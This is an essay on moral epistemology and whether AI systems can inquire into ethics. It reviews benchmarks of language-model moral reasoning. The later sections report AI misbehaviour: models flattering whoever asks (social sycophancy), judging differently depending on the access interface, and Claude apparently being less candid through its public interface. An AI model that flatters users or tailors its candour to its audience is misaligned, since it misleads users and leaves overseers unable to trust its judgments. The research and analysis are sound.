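In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a person tracks the truth of *p* only if she would not believe *p* if *p* were false. A nurse who reads a working thermometer meets this condition when she believes that a patient has a fever, because without the fever the reading would have been lower and she would not have believed the patient had one. If the thermometer is stuck at 39 degrees, she does not meet the condition, even if the patient has a fever.

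Many everyday moral beliefs can meet it too. Suppose the nurse believes that a certain woman should get the next bed because she is in the most pain. If that were false, the most likely reason would be that someone else was in more pain, and the nurse would have noticed. She tracks the moral claim by tracking the ordinary facts it depends on.

Basic moral principles are different. Most realists think that if equal pain counts equally whoever feels it, this is a necessary truth, one that holds in every possible situation. On the standard logic of "if it were" sentences, such a sentence is true when its second part holds in all the closest situations where its first part holds. If the first part is impossible, there are no such situations, so the sentence is true whatever its second part is. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to decide whether equal pain counts equally, and because it lands heads,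 he decides that it does. If the principle is necessarily true, he meets Nozick's condition that he would not believe it if it were false, and so does anyone else who believes it for any reason.

Philosophers have therefore looked for other conditions. One is safety, which means that the believer could not easily have been wrong. The truth of the principle cannot vary, but the doctor could easily have tossed tails and believed a falsehood, so his belief is unsafe. Nozick also required that the person would believe *p* in other situations where *p* is true, which gives a similar result.

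But safety still allows a kind of luck. A company might give every patient's pain equal weight in all its ranking machines because its founder likes symmetrical tables and never makes exceptions. If equal weighting is right, these machines could not easily have been wrong. Yet the founder's taste has nothing to do with why equal weighting is right, and she would have insisted just as firmly on a bad rule that made tidier tables.

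An explanatory link between the moral belief and the moral truth is missing. The truth might help explain the belief, as a fever explains a high thermometer reading. People's attitudes might help explain the truth, as the members' agreement explains why something is a rule of their club. Or something else might explain both, as falling air pressure explains both a barometer's reading and the storm that follows. Realists and their opponents disagree mainly about which of these explanations is available in ethics.

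### Street's evolutionary challenge

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists have no good explanation. She starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that their own survival matters, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to seek it out would leave few descendants.

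In her view, natural selection shaped people's unreflective tendencies to feel that something calls for a certain response, and these tendencies then influenced their considered judgments. She does not claim that people inherit moral opinions themselves. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and human ethics would look very different. She presents all this as conditional on the evolutionary story being roughly right.

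Realists then have to decide whether selection's influence on our values had anything to do with moral truth. If it did not, our values could match the moral truth only by luck, so most of our value judgments are probably false. Realists may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting. Street replies that reflection only tests some value judgments against others, so if selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we test with.

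Realists who accept that selection had something to do with moral truth will probably say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to survive, as speed helped cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one, the adaptive link account, which says that value judgments helped our ancestors because they led to useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. A woman who thinks she has reason to feed her children will tend to feed them, and more of them will live. Biologists can explain this without assuming that her judgment is true.

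The adaptive link account also explains tendencies that many people now reject. People readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which may have helped our ancestors direct aid to relatives and to those likely to return it. A realist can hardly explain this tendency by saying that outsiders really matter less. The hospital staff's discount may be an example of this tendency.

Moral insight might also be a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, as the ability to do astrophysics presumably is. Street thinks an ability specialised enough to detect independent moral truths could not have arisen by accident, any more than the human eye could. Her reply is less convincing if ethical inquiry mostly uses general abilities, such as comparing cases and noticing inconsistencies. But those abilities need moral premises to work on, and she would still have her doubts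 about where the premises came from.

### A machine that learned from approval

At the end of her paper, Street observes that other influences on people's values could raise the same dilemma. To do so, an influence must be extensive enough that most of our judgments would be in doubt if it distorted them, and the best explanation of those judgments must not appeal to moral truth.

Training on human approval seems to be an influence of this kind. People rate a language model's answers to moral questions highly when they approve of them, whether or not the answers are true. Training also acts directly on the model's judgments, whereas natural selection acted on ours only through unreflective tendencies. If the model calls the hospital's discount unfair, the ratings may fully explain why. If it reflects on its answers, it will rely on standards that the ratings also influenced.

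The parallel between natural selection and training fails because the raters are people with moral views, many of whom try to judge well, while natural selection was not an attempt to judge anything. If the raters' judgments are connected to moral truth, training can pass that connection on to the machine, as a student can learn chemistry from a teacher who knows it. A realist who can answer Street's argument about human beings has therefore already answered much of the same argument about the machine.

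A link of this sort is only as good as the raters. If they are right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and the model agrees with them 95 per cent of the time whether they are right or wrong, it will be right about 77 questions: 76 of the 80 they got right and 1 of the 20 they got wrong. If better training raises agreement to 100 per cent, the model will be right about 80 questions but wrong about all 20 that the raters got wrong. A model with its own link to moral truth would disagree with the raters much more often on those 20 questions than on the rest, but this pattern would be hard for the raters to detect because they do not know which 20 they got wrong.

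Training also differs from human evolution in that engineers can repeat it with different raters. Suppose they train two copies of a model, one with raters who approve of the discount and the other with raters who condemn it. If each copy simply adopts its raters' view, approval explains what both think. If both copies examine the records and conclude that the discount is unfair, approval cannot be the whole explanation. This would not prove realism, since both copies might have learned the same idea of fairness from the same books.

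### How realists reply

Some realists identify moral facts with natural facts, which creatures could have evolved to detect as they detect fires and cliffs. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, because people would need to be right about *which* natural facts are the moral ones. She does not count the view as realist if people's attitudes determine which ones are, and if attitudes don't determine this, realists must explain how anyone came to be right about it.

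Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. Other critics say that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the common response that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that reasons for action do. Street accepts that her argument extends to reasons for belief. But the further it extends, the harder it is to rely on the scientific reasoning that supports its first premise.

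Realists have also appealed to physical pain, which seems bad whatever anybody thinks about it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. It seems wrong to insist that the sensation still gives him a reason to stop it. But if we say that it is no longer pain because he doesn't mind it, we make the badness of pain depend on the sufferer's dislike of it. Some realists reply that they never denied this and claim only that moral facts are independent of people's beliefs and judgments. The reply fits the hospital case, where the patients clearly dislike their pain. The question there is whether this gives the staff an equally strong reason to help each patient, and the answer might still not depend on the staff's own opinion.

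Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain how people can access moral truths. His own account uses a third factor that explains both a moral belief and its truth.

1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection favours creatures whose attitudes help them to survive, and valuing survival is one such attitude.
3. So selection tends to give creatures attitudes that fit the truth, although moral facts did not cause those attitudes.

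If this is right, our value judgments were not mostly wrong to begin with, and people could use the sound ones to correct the others. The obvious objection is that step 1 is itself a value judgment of the kind in dispute. Realists can answer that every defence of a basic source of belief is circular in this way; for example, nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them.

That answer is fair, but it makes the strategy easy to misuse. The hospital staff could argue that these patients' pain matters half as much as other people's, that years of working together taught them to give it half weight, and that their experience therefore led them to the truth. A company could argue that what its raters like is good, so a model trained to please them must have good values. These arguments have the same form as Enoch's. His is better only because its first step is more plausible,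 and we have to judge that for ourselves. A third factor can show that realism is compatible with dependable moral belief, but not that a particular person or machine has dependable moral beliefs.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, uses this dependence on a moral premise to argue that the dilemma gives realists no new reason to worry. They can accept one side of it if a certain normative claim, such as the claim that pain is bad, is true, and the other side if the claim is false. If pain is bad, selection led us to a true belief, and if it isn't, our values are badly mistaken and realists should want a sceptical conclusion. This shows that realism is consistent, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether the claim is true.

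Another of Enoch's arguments starts from inquiry itself. As Worsnip explains, Enoch thinks we may believe in irreducibly normative truths because deliberation cannot do without them, just as we may believe in other things because our explanations cannot do without them. A doctor who wonders which patient should get the last bed is trying to find the correct answer, and she does not think that choosing an answer will make it correct. This describes deliberation well, but it does not show that the answer is independent of everyone's attitudes, since constructivists also believe that she could choose wrongly. It is also unclear why our needing to assume something should make it likely to be true, since a gambler may need to believe that his luck will turn in order to keep playing.

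Finding a moral fact might not end deliberation. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that knowing what one ought to do, as a matter of fact, does not settle what to do, even if Timothy Williamson is right that people know many moral truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. The doctor could know that she ought to give up the bed and still ask whether to give it up. Christine Korsgaard has long made a related objection, which McPherson (2020) describes as the most familiar contemporary version of one of two general challenges to normative realism.

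### What constructivists can mean by inquiry

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard argues that self-conscious beings cannot simply act on their impulses. A nurse who notices that she wants to go home can ask whether this wish is a reason to go. To answer, she considers whether she can endorse acting on it as the person she takes herself to be, such as a nurse or a mother. Korsgaard calls such descriptions practical identities. She thinks they give a person reasons only because that person values herself as a being who needs reasons, and that anyone who values this in herself must value it in others too.

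For Korsgaard, ethical inquiry is reflection on what one can will or endorse. The staff would inquire into the discount by asking whether they could endorse it while regarding these patients as people whose reasons count as much as their own. This makes the inquiry requirement easier to defend, because Korsgaard thinks a being that could not step back from its impulses would have no reasons to act on, moral or otherwise.

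The most disputed step is from valuing one's own humanity to valuing other people's. An egoist could accept that his own humanity matters to him and deny that anyone else's does. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are, so nobody can have reasons that count only for himself. Many philosophers doubt this. If she is wrong, reflection might lead different agents to different conclusions.

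Street accepts that consequence. On the constructivist view she sketches, a person has a reason if the judgment that he has it would be among his value judgments after he had tested them all against each other. This explains how moral beliefs can be reliable. Natural selection and upbringing give us our first attitudes, and the moral truth is whatever those attitudes support after scrutiny, so our beliefs don't need luck to match it. The view also allows for mistakes. The staff can find no difference between the two groups of patients that they would accept as a reason for the discount, so the discount is wrong by their own standards.

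But a consistent version of JoJo, the dictator's son in Wolf's example, might test his love of cruelty against everything else he values and find no conflict. On this view, he would have made no mistake. The same is true of the machine that wants only to maximise the number of patients discharged. It could reflect without error and never learn that pain matters, because for that machine this would not be true. It might even satisfy the inquiry requirement as this kind of constructivist understands it, but Korsgaard would say that the machine had not reflected far enough.

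This difference affects whether we can expect a reflective machine to be decent. If Korsgaard is right, the ability to reflect brings with it some commitment to other people. On Street's view, whether the machine is decent depends entirely on the attitudes it starts with, many of which its designers choose.

### What expressivists can mean by inquiry

Expressivists seem to find inquiry harder to explain, because attitudes such as approval are not true or false as descriptions are. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to show that people can still inquire into ethics. Both begin with what moral judgments do. In a passage that Street quotes, Blackburn writes that an attitude's function is "to mediate the move from features of a situation to a reaction", which is close to Street's adaptive link account. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard proposes that calling an act wrong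 expresses acceptance of norms under which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. On this view, a nurse who wonders whether the discount is wrong is unsure which norms to accept.

Blackburn calls his programme quasi-realism because it aims to show that expressivists are entitled to talk as realists do. He uses "true" in a thin sense, in which "it is true that the discount is wrong" means no more than "the discount is wrong". Expressivists can therefore agree that inquiry aims at moral truth. In their view, the nurse is trying to improve her attitudes. She may realise that she formed hers among colleagues who had never sat up at night with these patients. If she disapproves of forming attitudes in such ignorance, she has grounds for thinking her present attitude is mistaken, since she might give it up if she knew the patients better.

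To inquire in this sense, a machine would need attitudes towards its own ways of forming attitudes. The hospital's ranking machine has none, so it does not improve its attitudes when engineers correct its weights. The auditor might count as inquiring if it treated gaps in its reading as a reason to distrust its conclusions and then looked for what was missing. An expressivist who thinks moral attitudes are feelings will add that the auditor must also be able to feel.

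The philosopher Andy Egan has pointed out a difficulty in the quasi-realist account of mistakes. A person's attitude could be wrong and still survive every change that he would count as an improvement. The nurse can believe this of JoJo but not easily of herself, because on Blackburn's account a mistake of hers is an attitude that would not survive the changes she would count as improvements. Blackburn rejects the objection. Even if Egan is right, the damage to the inquiry requirement is limited, because an agent meets the requirement if it can question each of its values while relying on the others.

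### Rawls's two moral powers

John Rawls designed his political philosophy to avoid disputes of this kind. He thought that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and metaphysics, so they need an account of what a person is that they can accept whatever they think about those subjects. In *Political Liberalism*, having two moral powers is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society where questions of political justice arise:

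- The capacity for a sense of justice is the capacity to understand and apply the principles of justice, as the fair terms of social cooperation, and normally to be moved by an effective desire to act from them, not merely in accordance with them.
- The capacity for a conception of the good is the capacity to form a view of one's own good, or "rational advantage", to revise that view and to pursue it rationally.

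Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both. The hardest part to attribute to such a system is acting *from* principles. Rawls wanted to rule out citizens who obey just laws while it suits them but are ready to stop when the balance of power shifts. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that the commitment's firmness across changing circumstances matters, not how it feels. Training or internal monitoring could produce that firmness in a machine. People could test it by placing the system in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, then checking whether it stuck to the principles when they no longer served its interests.

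Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a similar case for the other power. An artist may devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and her devotion is still a conception of the good. A machine could likewise aim to learn as much as it can or to help people in need, and could change its aims over time. They do not think current systems have either power. They expect engineers would have to design for these powers deliberately, by giving a system lasting memory and stable commitments, among other things.

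This standard requires less inquiry than the inquiry requirement does. Rawls mentions revision only in the second power, which concerns a person's own good. For the first, citizens must know the principles of justice and the general beliefs that support them, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that Rawls says nobody has to pursue the philosophical justification further. A citizen who never asked whether the principles were correct could still have a good sense of justice. Political membership is different from moral agency, so the two can have different standards without contradiction.

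Firmness can also work against inquiry. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar count it as an advantage that designers could make a machine's commitment more durable than a person's, since people are prone to weakness and self-deception. But if the hospital's principles include the discount, a machine that never wavers from them will preserve it more reliably than the staff did. A machine that filters out its own forbidden actions might also behave justly in every test without understanding why those actions are unjust. Such a filter would not be enough for the first power, which requires understanding as well as firmness. However, a commitment to justice worth having would also include a willingness to find out that one's present principles are unjust.

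### Testing maxims without a will

Sanwoolu (2025) sets a standard for machines that relies even less on the nature of moral truth. She grants that AI systems cannot be moral agents as Immanuel Kant understood them, because they lack free will and do not give themselves the law they act on. She argues that they can still use Kant's test, the formula of universal law, which requires people to act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that they could also will everyone to follow.

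Critics have long complained that the test does not explain how to choose a maxim. In an example Sanwoolu takes from Jonathan Dancy, causing pain is wrong, but perhaps not if the pain is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong after all if the prisoner was innocent. Someone who leaves out one of these facts will test the wrong maxim. Sanwoolu answers that people have practical judgment, which lets them revise a maxim as they notice what matters. For example, a man who has promised to give Toby $5,000 starts with the maxim of always keeping promises. When he remembers that he promised under duress, he replaces that maxim with one that permits breaking such promises.

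Machines lack practical judgment, but she suggests that transformer models have something that plays the same role. They weigh each word against the others, so they can tell what "lies" means in "speak no lies" and in "he lies down". She admits that this is not moral decision-making. Inferring a word's meaning from context is also very different from recognizing that duress matters to a promise, although a model trained on enough text about promises may well do both.

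Sanwoolu tried the idea on Google's Gemini. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven and asked for his maxim and whether he could universalise it. Gemini suggested a maxim of using the oven despite the waste and concluded that it failed. When she asked for other possible maxims, it offered three. The first, using whatever appliances he had regardless of efficiency, probably failed. The second, using the oven because he could not afford a better one, might pass or fail. The third, using it just this once while working towards something more sustainable, would probably pass.

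She notices that Gemini mostly predicted what would happen if everyone wasted energy. A Kantian would ask whether Harry could consistently *will* that everyone act as he did. Another problem is that Gemini's verdict on the same act ranged from failing to probably passing, depending on which maxim it attributed to Harry. His actual maxim depends on his reasons, which the prompt did not mention. A single conversation with a model that nobody had trained for the task cannot show how well such a model could do it.

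The hospital machine would face the same difficulty. "When beds are short, I will give this group's pain half weight" seems to fail the test, because the staff could not will that others treat their own pain that way. "I will rank patients by the hospital's usual weights" sounds harmless and might pass, though it produces the same list. A machine that tested only the second maxim would miss the fault. To find it, the machine would already have to treat group membership as something the maxim might need to mention.

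Sanwoolu proposes that machines learn the method by watching how a Kantian agent behaves and inferring what the agent values. That would give them a procedure for criticising particular rules, which is a useful part of ethical inquiry. But her machine would default to Kant's test, and nothing in her proposal enables it to ask whether that test is the right one, which Sparks thinks a moral judge must be able to do. On Korsgaard's view, the machine would also lack a will. She holds that the question of what one can will is for a being with a will to answer, whereas the machine would answer it for an imaginary being. Sanwoolu would agree, since she never claims that the machine is a moral agent.

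### What is left of the requirement

The inquiry requirement combines an ability to question one's values with an aim, which is moral truth. The aim changes from one metaethical view to another, but the ability remains on all of them except possibly the error theory.

| View | What the inquirer is trying to find | What could make a sincere inquirer fail |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Truths that hold whatever anyone thinks | Having no dependable link to those truths |
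| Korsgaard's constructivism | What any reflective being could will or endorse | Stopping reflection too soon |
| Street's constructivism | What the inquirer's own values support after scrutiny | Overlooking a conflict among those values, or a relevant fact |
| Expressivism | Better attitudes, which the inquirer may call true ones | Keeping an attitude that would not survive improvement |

The evolutionary challenge is most serious for realists. If it succeeds, people and machines that inquire into moral truth would probably not find it, but it would not follow that they cannot inquire. The requirement concerns what an agent can attempt, so a realist could accept Street's first conclusion, that our moral beliefs are mostly unreliable, and still regard the nurse as a moral agent because she can ask whether the discount is right. It would be strange, though, to attach so much importance to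 an ability that hardly ever worked. Realists who defend the requirement therefore have good reason to want an answer to the challenge, for machines as well as people.

Error theorists, the best known being J. L. Mackie, think that moral claims are meant to state objective facts but that no such facts exist, so no moral claim is true. They can still allow that people inquire into ethics. A doctor can try to find out whether the discount is wrong, just as a prospector can search for gold in a river that has none. An error theorist should add that if the doctor inquires well enough, she will discover that nothing is morally wrong.

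Defining a moral agent as a being that can act for moral reasons creates a problem for error theorists. If nothing counts morally for or against anything, there are no such reasons and so no moral agents. The inquiry requirement is then true only because there are no moral agents for it to apply to. An error theorist who wants a useful distinction should ask which beings *treat* considerations as moral reasons and can revise the rules they live by. Mackie thought that people should go on making moral rules because they need them to live together. The staff, and perhaps the auditor, could still ask whether the discount serves any purpose that staff and patients share. An error theorist who denies that the auditor is a moral agent on the ground that there is no moral truth for it to find must also deny that the doctor is one.

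## What tests of language models show about moral inquiry

Whether language models can question the values they learned is partly an empirical matter, and researchers have tested models on moral questions since about 2020. Most of these tests measure how often a model's verdicts match people's. This measure cannot distinguish a model that inquires into moral questions from one that imitates human verdicts, and it may even favour the imitator.

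### Why agreement with people is a poor test

Suppose researchers ask a group of raters 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions. The raters all give the same answers, and they are right about 900 questions. On the other 100, they all make the same mistake, as the hospital staff did. The researchers then ask three models the same questions.

The first model imitates the raters perfectly. The second inquires into each question and corrects 60 of the raters' 100 mistakes, but it gets 20 questions wrong that the raters got right. The third is just careless and gives wrong answers to 80 questions that the raters got right.

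| Model | Agrees with the raters | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 1,000 | 900 |
| Inquirer | 920 | 940 |
| Careless model | 920 | 820 |

The inquirer has the most right answers, but a test of agreement with the raters ranks it below the imitator and level with the careless model. A score of 920 shows only that a model disagreed with the raters on 80 questions. If the raters were right about all 80, the model has 820 right answers, and if they were wrong about all 80, it has 980. The raters' original answers can't settle who was right, so someone would have to reconsider those 80 questions.

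The example assumes that the questions have right answers, but any view on which people can be mistaken about ethics allows some version of it.

Most tests nevertheless measure agreement. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75 per cent), researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts.

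Their main objection to this practice is that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems, so researchers have to combine many answers into one standard. Different ways of combining them give different standards, some of which are incoherent. Suppose three raters consider whether two groups' pain should count equally, whether the groups are in equal pain, and whether they should therefore have equal priority. Anna says yes to all three. Ben says yes to the first and no to the second, and Carla says the reverse, so both say no to the third. The majority then says yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A model that matched the majority on every question would therefore be inconsistent, even though each rater is consistent.

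### Judging reasons as well as verdicts

Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Such a test would not penalise a model for every departure from the majority. But somebody has to set the acceptable range, a difficulty Brophy's criteria also face.

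Reasons are more informative than verdicts because researchers can check them in other cases. If a model's stated reason for making a patient wait is that she arrived later, for example, researchers can check whether that reason holds for other patients. In 33 of the 69 papers, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, and in 27 they assessed the quality of the reasoning. They did not investigate in any of the papers whether the stated reasons had produced the verdicts. A model that had learned to write good justifications could therefore have done well in all of them, even if those justifications had no effect on its verdicts.

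Nearly all the papers also use cases in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and testing it on the rest. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and had them find the relevant facts. The auditor's most impressive achievement was to notice the waiting times when nobody had mentioned them, and hardly any test gives a model the chance to do that.

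*MoReBench* (2025) attempts to grade language models' moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas. In some, the model advises a person, while in others it must decide what to do itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers, about 23 per dilemma. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a point that would badly damage an answer to +3 for an essential one. Another language model then checked which criteria each of 14 models satisfied in its thinking trace, the text it produces before its final answer.

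On average, the models satisfied 81.1 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9 per cent of those about weighing considerations against each other. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 41.5 per cent, but its results for the individual models average 47.9.) In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, GPT-5-mini connected the coaches' worry about pupils' critical thinking with the risk that the pupils would soon play worse in tournaments, but Gemini-2.5-Pro did not. Being good at mathematics or programming did not help much. The correlations between the models' scores on this test and on four popular benchmarks were between −0.245 and 0.216.

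This scoring has a clear advantage over measuring agreement because it doesn't penalize a model for an unpopular verdict if the model argues well. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

A model would still get no credit for raising a consideration that the experts had missed, because no criterion would reward it. The problem with shared mistakes therefore applies to reasons too. The makers also removed scenarios that contained discrimination or bias. They had good motives, but a case like the hospital's might have been removed as well.

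The thinking traces are also uncertain evidence. For commercial models they are usually summaries of the original text, and models with better traces did not clearly give better final answers. The correlation between trace scores and answer scores was 0.47 after correcting for length, which was not statistically significant, and 0.21 without the correction. *MoReBench* can distinguish better moral reasoning from worse, but a model could do well by learning which points philosophers like to see, so a high score does not show whether the model is inquiring or imitating.

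A companion set of 150 examples tests whether models can reason within a given moral theory. The models scored 65.9 per cent on average with Kant's ethics and 64.8 per cent with utilitarianism, but 56.7 per cent with a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. The machine in Sparks's argument, which follows a built-in theory, might do very well on these examples even though it cannot ask whether that theory is right.

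### Changes that should make no difference

Someone thinking about a moral case should reach the same verdict however the options are labeled. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as slight as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They also found that how earlier researchers presented the options had biased the results, so they reject others' conclusions about the models' moral judgments.

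*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, reports a related weakness. The models tested were more biased towards inaction than people were. Most were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could change their advice. Such a model may say no when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague, and also when she asks whether she should keep quiet.

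People do not share this habit to the same degree, so the models were not simply imitating them. But the models weren't inquiring either, since the word "no" is not a reason for anything. A model's disagreement with people therefore does not show that it has thought for itself, just as it did not for the careless model above.

In other cases, models reproduce a pattern that people do show. Most people are less willing to kill one person to save several by pushing him to his death than by diverting a trolley towards him. *A moral Turing test* put dilemmas of this sort to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, and the models showed the same effect. This looks like imitation, but the pattern alone does not rule out moral inquiry. Some philosophers think that the difference between pushing and diverting matters morally, and an inquirer who agreed with them would give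 the same answers.

However, the way language models are trained gives a general reason to suspect imitation. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that the models learn to predict words and so tend to reproduce the most common patterns of use in their training text. If most of what people wrote about a hospital took the discount for granted, a model would have to overcome that tendency to question the discount.

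### Models that side with whoever is asking

Some tests compare a model's moral judgments with each other instead of with people's. This lets researchers find contradictions without first deciding which judgments are right.

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, then read the two versions in separate prompts and could answer only that the writer was at fault or was not. On average, a model judged both writers not at fault in 48 per cent of the pairs.

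This is one form of what they call social sycophancy, protecting the user's self-image more than is warranted. In related work, Cheng (2025) reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when the users mentioned manipulation. Cheng and colleagues also found that datasets of people's preferences, which developers use in training, reward socially sycophantic replies.

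The 48 per cent figure is hard to interpret exactly, partly because sometimes neither person in a quarrel is at fault. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the flipped version the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A sensible person might say neither was wrong, but the test counts that as sycophancy. Rewriting a story from the other person's side can also affect the result, because people leave things out when they tell their own side.

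Low scores are also hard to interpret. A model that answered by tossing a coin would clear both writers in 25 per cent of pairs. A model that blamed every writer would score zero, the best possible score, without assessing any of the conflicts. Requiring opposite verdicts on the two versions would be stricter, but it would be fair only for conflicts in which exactly one person is to blame.

A high score is still evidence against a claim that a model inquires, because it suggests that the model's verdict depends on who is speaking. But the test can detect only deference to the user, not deference to the forum. A model that perfectly imitated the forum's verdicts would blame one writer in each pair and pass.

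Newer models still have the problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both through the programming interface that developers use and through the website or app that the public uses. DeepSeek cleared both writers in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0 per cent through the public one. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both 24.2 percentage points more often through the public interface.

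Chance does not explain these differences. Klem and Peters submitted every prompt to the public interfaces three times, and in 91.4 per cent of cases a model classified a pair the same way all three times. Companies often add instructions and filters to the public versions, but they could not establish which of these, if any, caused the differences. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's origins in China, where people may place more value on social harmony, partly explain its result. But both interfaces have the same developer, so its origins cannot be the whole explanation.

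Suppose the auditor objected to the discount when the engineers questioned it through one interface but defended the discount when the doctors used another. We would then have to ask whether the whole system inquires, including the instructions the company adds, because it would be misleading to say that the model either does or does not inquire.

The test also gave the models little opportunity to think. For these pairs, Klem and Peters asked for a verdict with no explanation, and they switched off or reduced the models' extended reasoning where they could. Because the test restricted reflection, it cannot show that the models are incapable of it. A doctor asked to settle a quarrel between two colleagues in one word, after hearing only one of them, might also favour that colleague. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, reports that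 DeepSeek R1, a model built to reason at length, was less prone to moral sycophancy. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that some failures come from answering without reflection.

### Helping when it costs more

In an older experiment, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) tried to find out why a machine behaves well. Their paper, *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, starts with the example of a man who volunteers at a charity. If he quits as soon as the woman he wanted to impress stops coming, he was probably there for her. If he continues when volunteering becomes harder and less rewarding, he seems to care about the work.

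They applied this idea to reinforcement learners in a simple simulated world where two agents collect fruit. The tall agent can reach and eat any of the fruit. The short one cannot reach the trees and can digest only yellow fruit, which looks the same as red fruit to the tall agent. Helping takes three steps: the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall one picks it and drops it, and the short one eats it. The researchers also put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, so that the tall agent had to go without food while it crossed to help.

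The tall agent's reward gave it something like a concern for its partner. Whenever its own recent rewards were ahead of the short agent's, it lost a fraction, β, of the difference. With a β of 0.75, for example, it would lose 4.5 for a lead of 6. The researchers trained one agent at each of three β settings, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with deserts up to size 15, then tested them with deserts up to size 20. As the desert grew, the agent with a β of 0.75 helped most and the one with 0.5 helped less. The agent with 0.25 stopped helping altogether once helping required a sacrifice.

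Mao and colleagues say their results do not yet support any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, because an agent that crosses any desert out of habit would also look devoted. To rule this out, they would have to show that the same agent gives up morally neutral tasks when those become demanding, and they had not run that comparison. They also doubt that their agents would have noticed if the short agent had disappeared.

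Even a complete version of this experiment would test only whether an agent has a stable concern for others, which is closer to responsiveness to moral reasons. It would not test for inquiry, because the researchers chose how much each agent would mind being ahead, and no agent could ask whether that was the right amount.

The method could help us study what an agent does after it has inquired. Snoswell and colleagues hold that language models understand far more about morality than their behaviour shows. If the auditor dropped its objection to the discount as soon as the objection delayed its other work, we would doubt that its conclusion guided its actions.

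### What Anthropic wants Claude to do

Anthropic has made ethical inquiry an explicit goal for its Claude models. In January 2026 it published a constitution for them, a document that describes the character it hopes they will have and that it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility suited to an unsettled question in science, to divide its confidence among several moral views, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. This is very close to ethical inquiry as defined here.

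Under the constitution, Claude may reach unusual views in discussion, but it should keep a strong presumption in favour of conventional behaviour. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, it should doubt the reasoning.

There is a good case for this caution. In the 1,000-question example, the inquirer disagreed with the raters 80 times and was wrong in 20 of those cases. If nobody can tell which 20, it should not act on all 80. But the rule could also help preserve shared mistakes. In a society where nearly everyone approved of the hospital's discount, a model that concluded the discount was unjust would have a reason to distrust its own argument. It could reply that people in that society also value fairness. It could also state its objection without changing the rankings, though the effect would then depend largely on whether anyone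 listened.

The constitution sets out an aim but is not evidence that Claude achieves it. Klem and Peters found that, in cases where the forum had blamed the writer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided direct criticism or guidance 31.2 percentage points more often through the public interface than through the programming interface. This suggests that Claude is not equally candid with everyone, though tact may explain some of the difference.

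The aim also makes testing harder, because training a model on descriptions of an open-minded inquirer may produce a model that inquires, or one that only uses the phrases such a person would use.

### A test that could separate inquiry from imitation

A better test would have to distinguish an inquirer from a skilled imitator. It would use paired trials so that a model could not do well merely by changing its mind often or objecting to everything.

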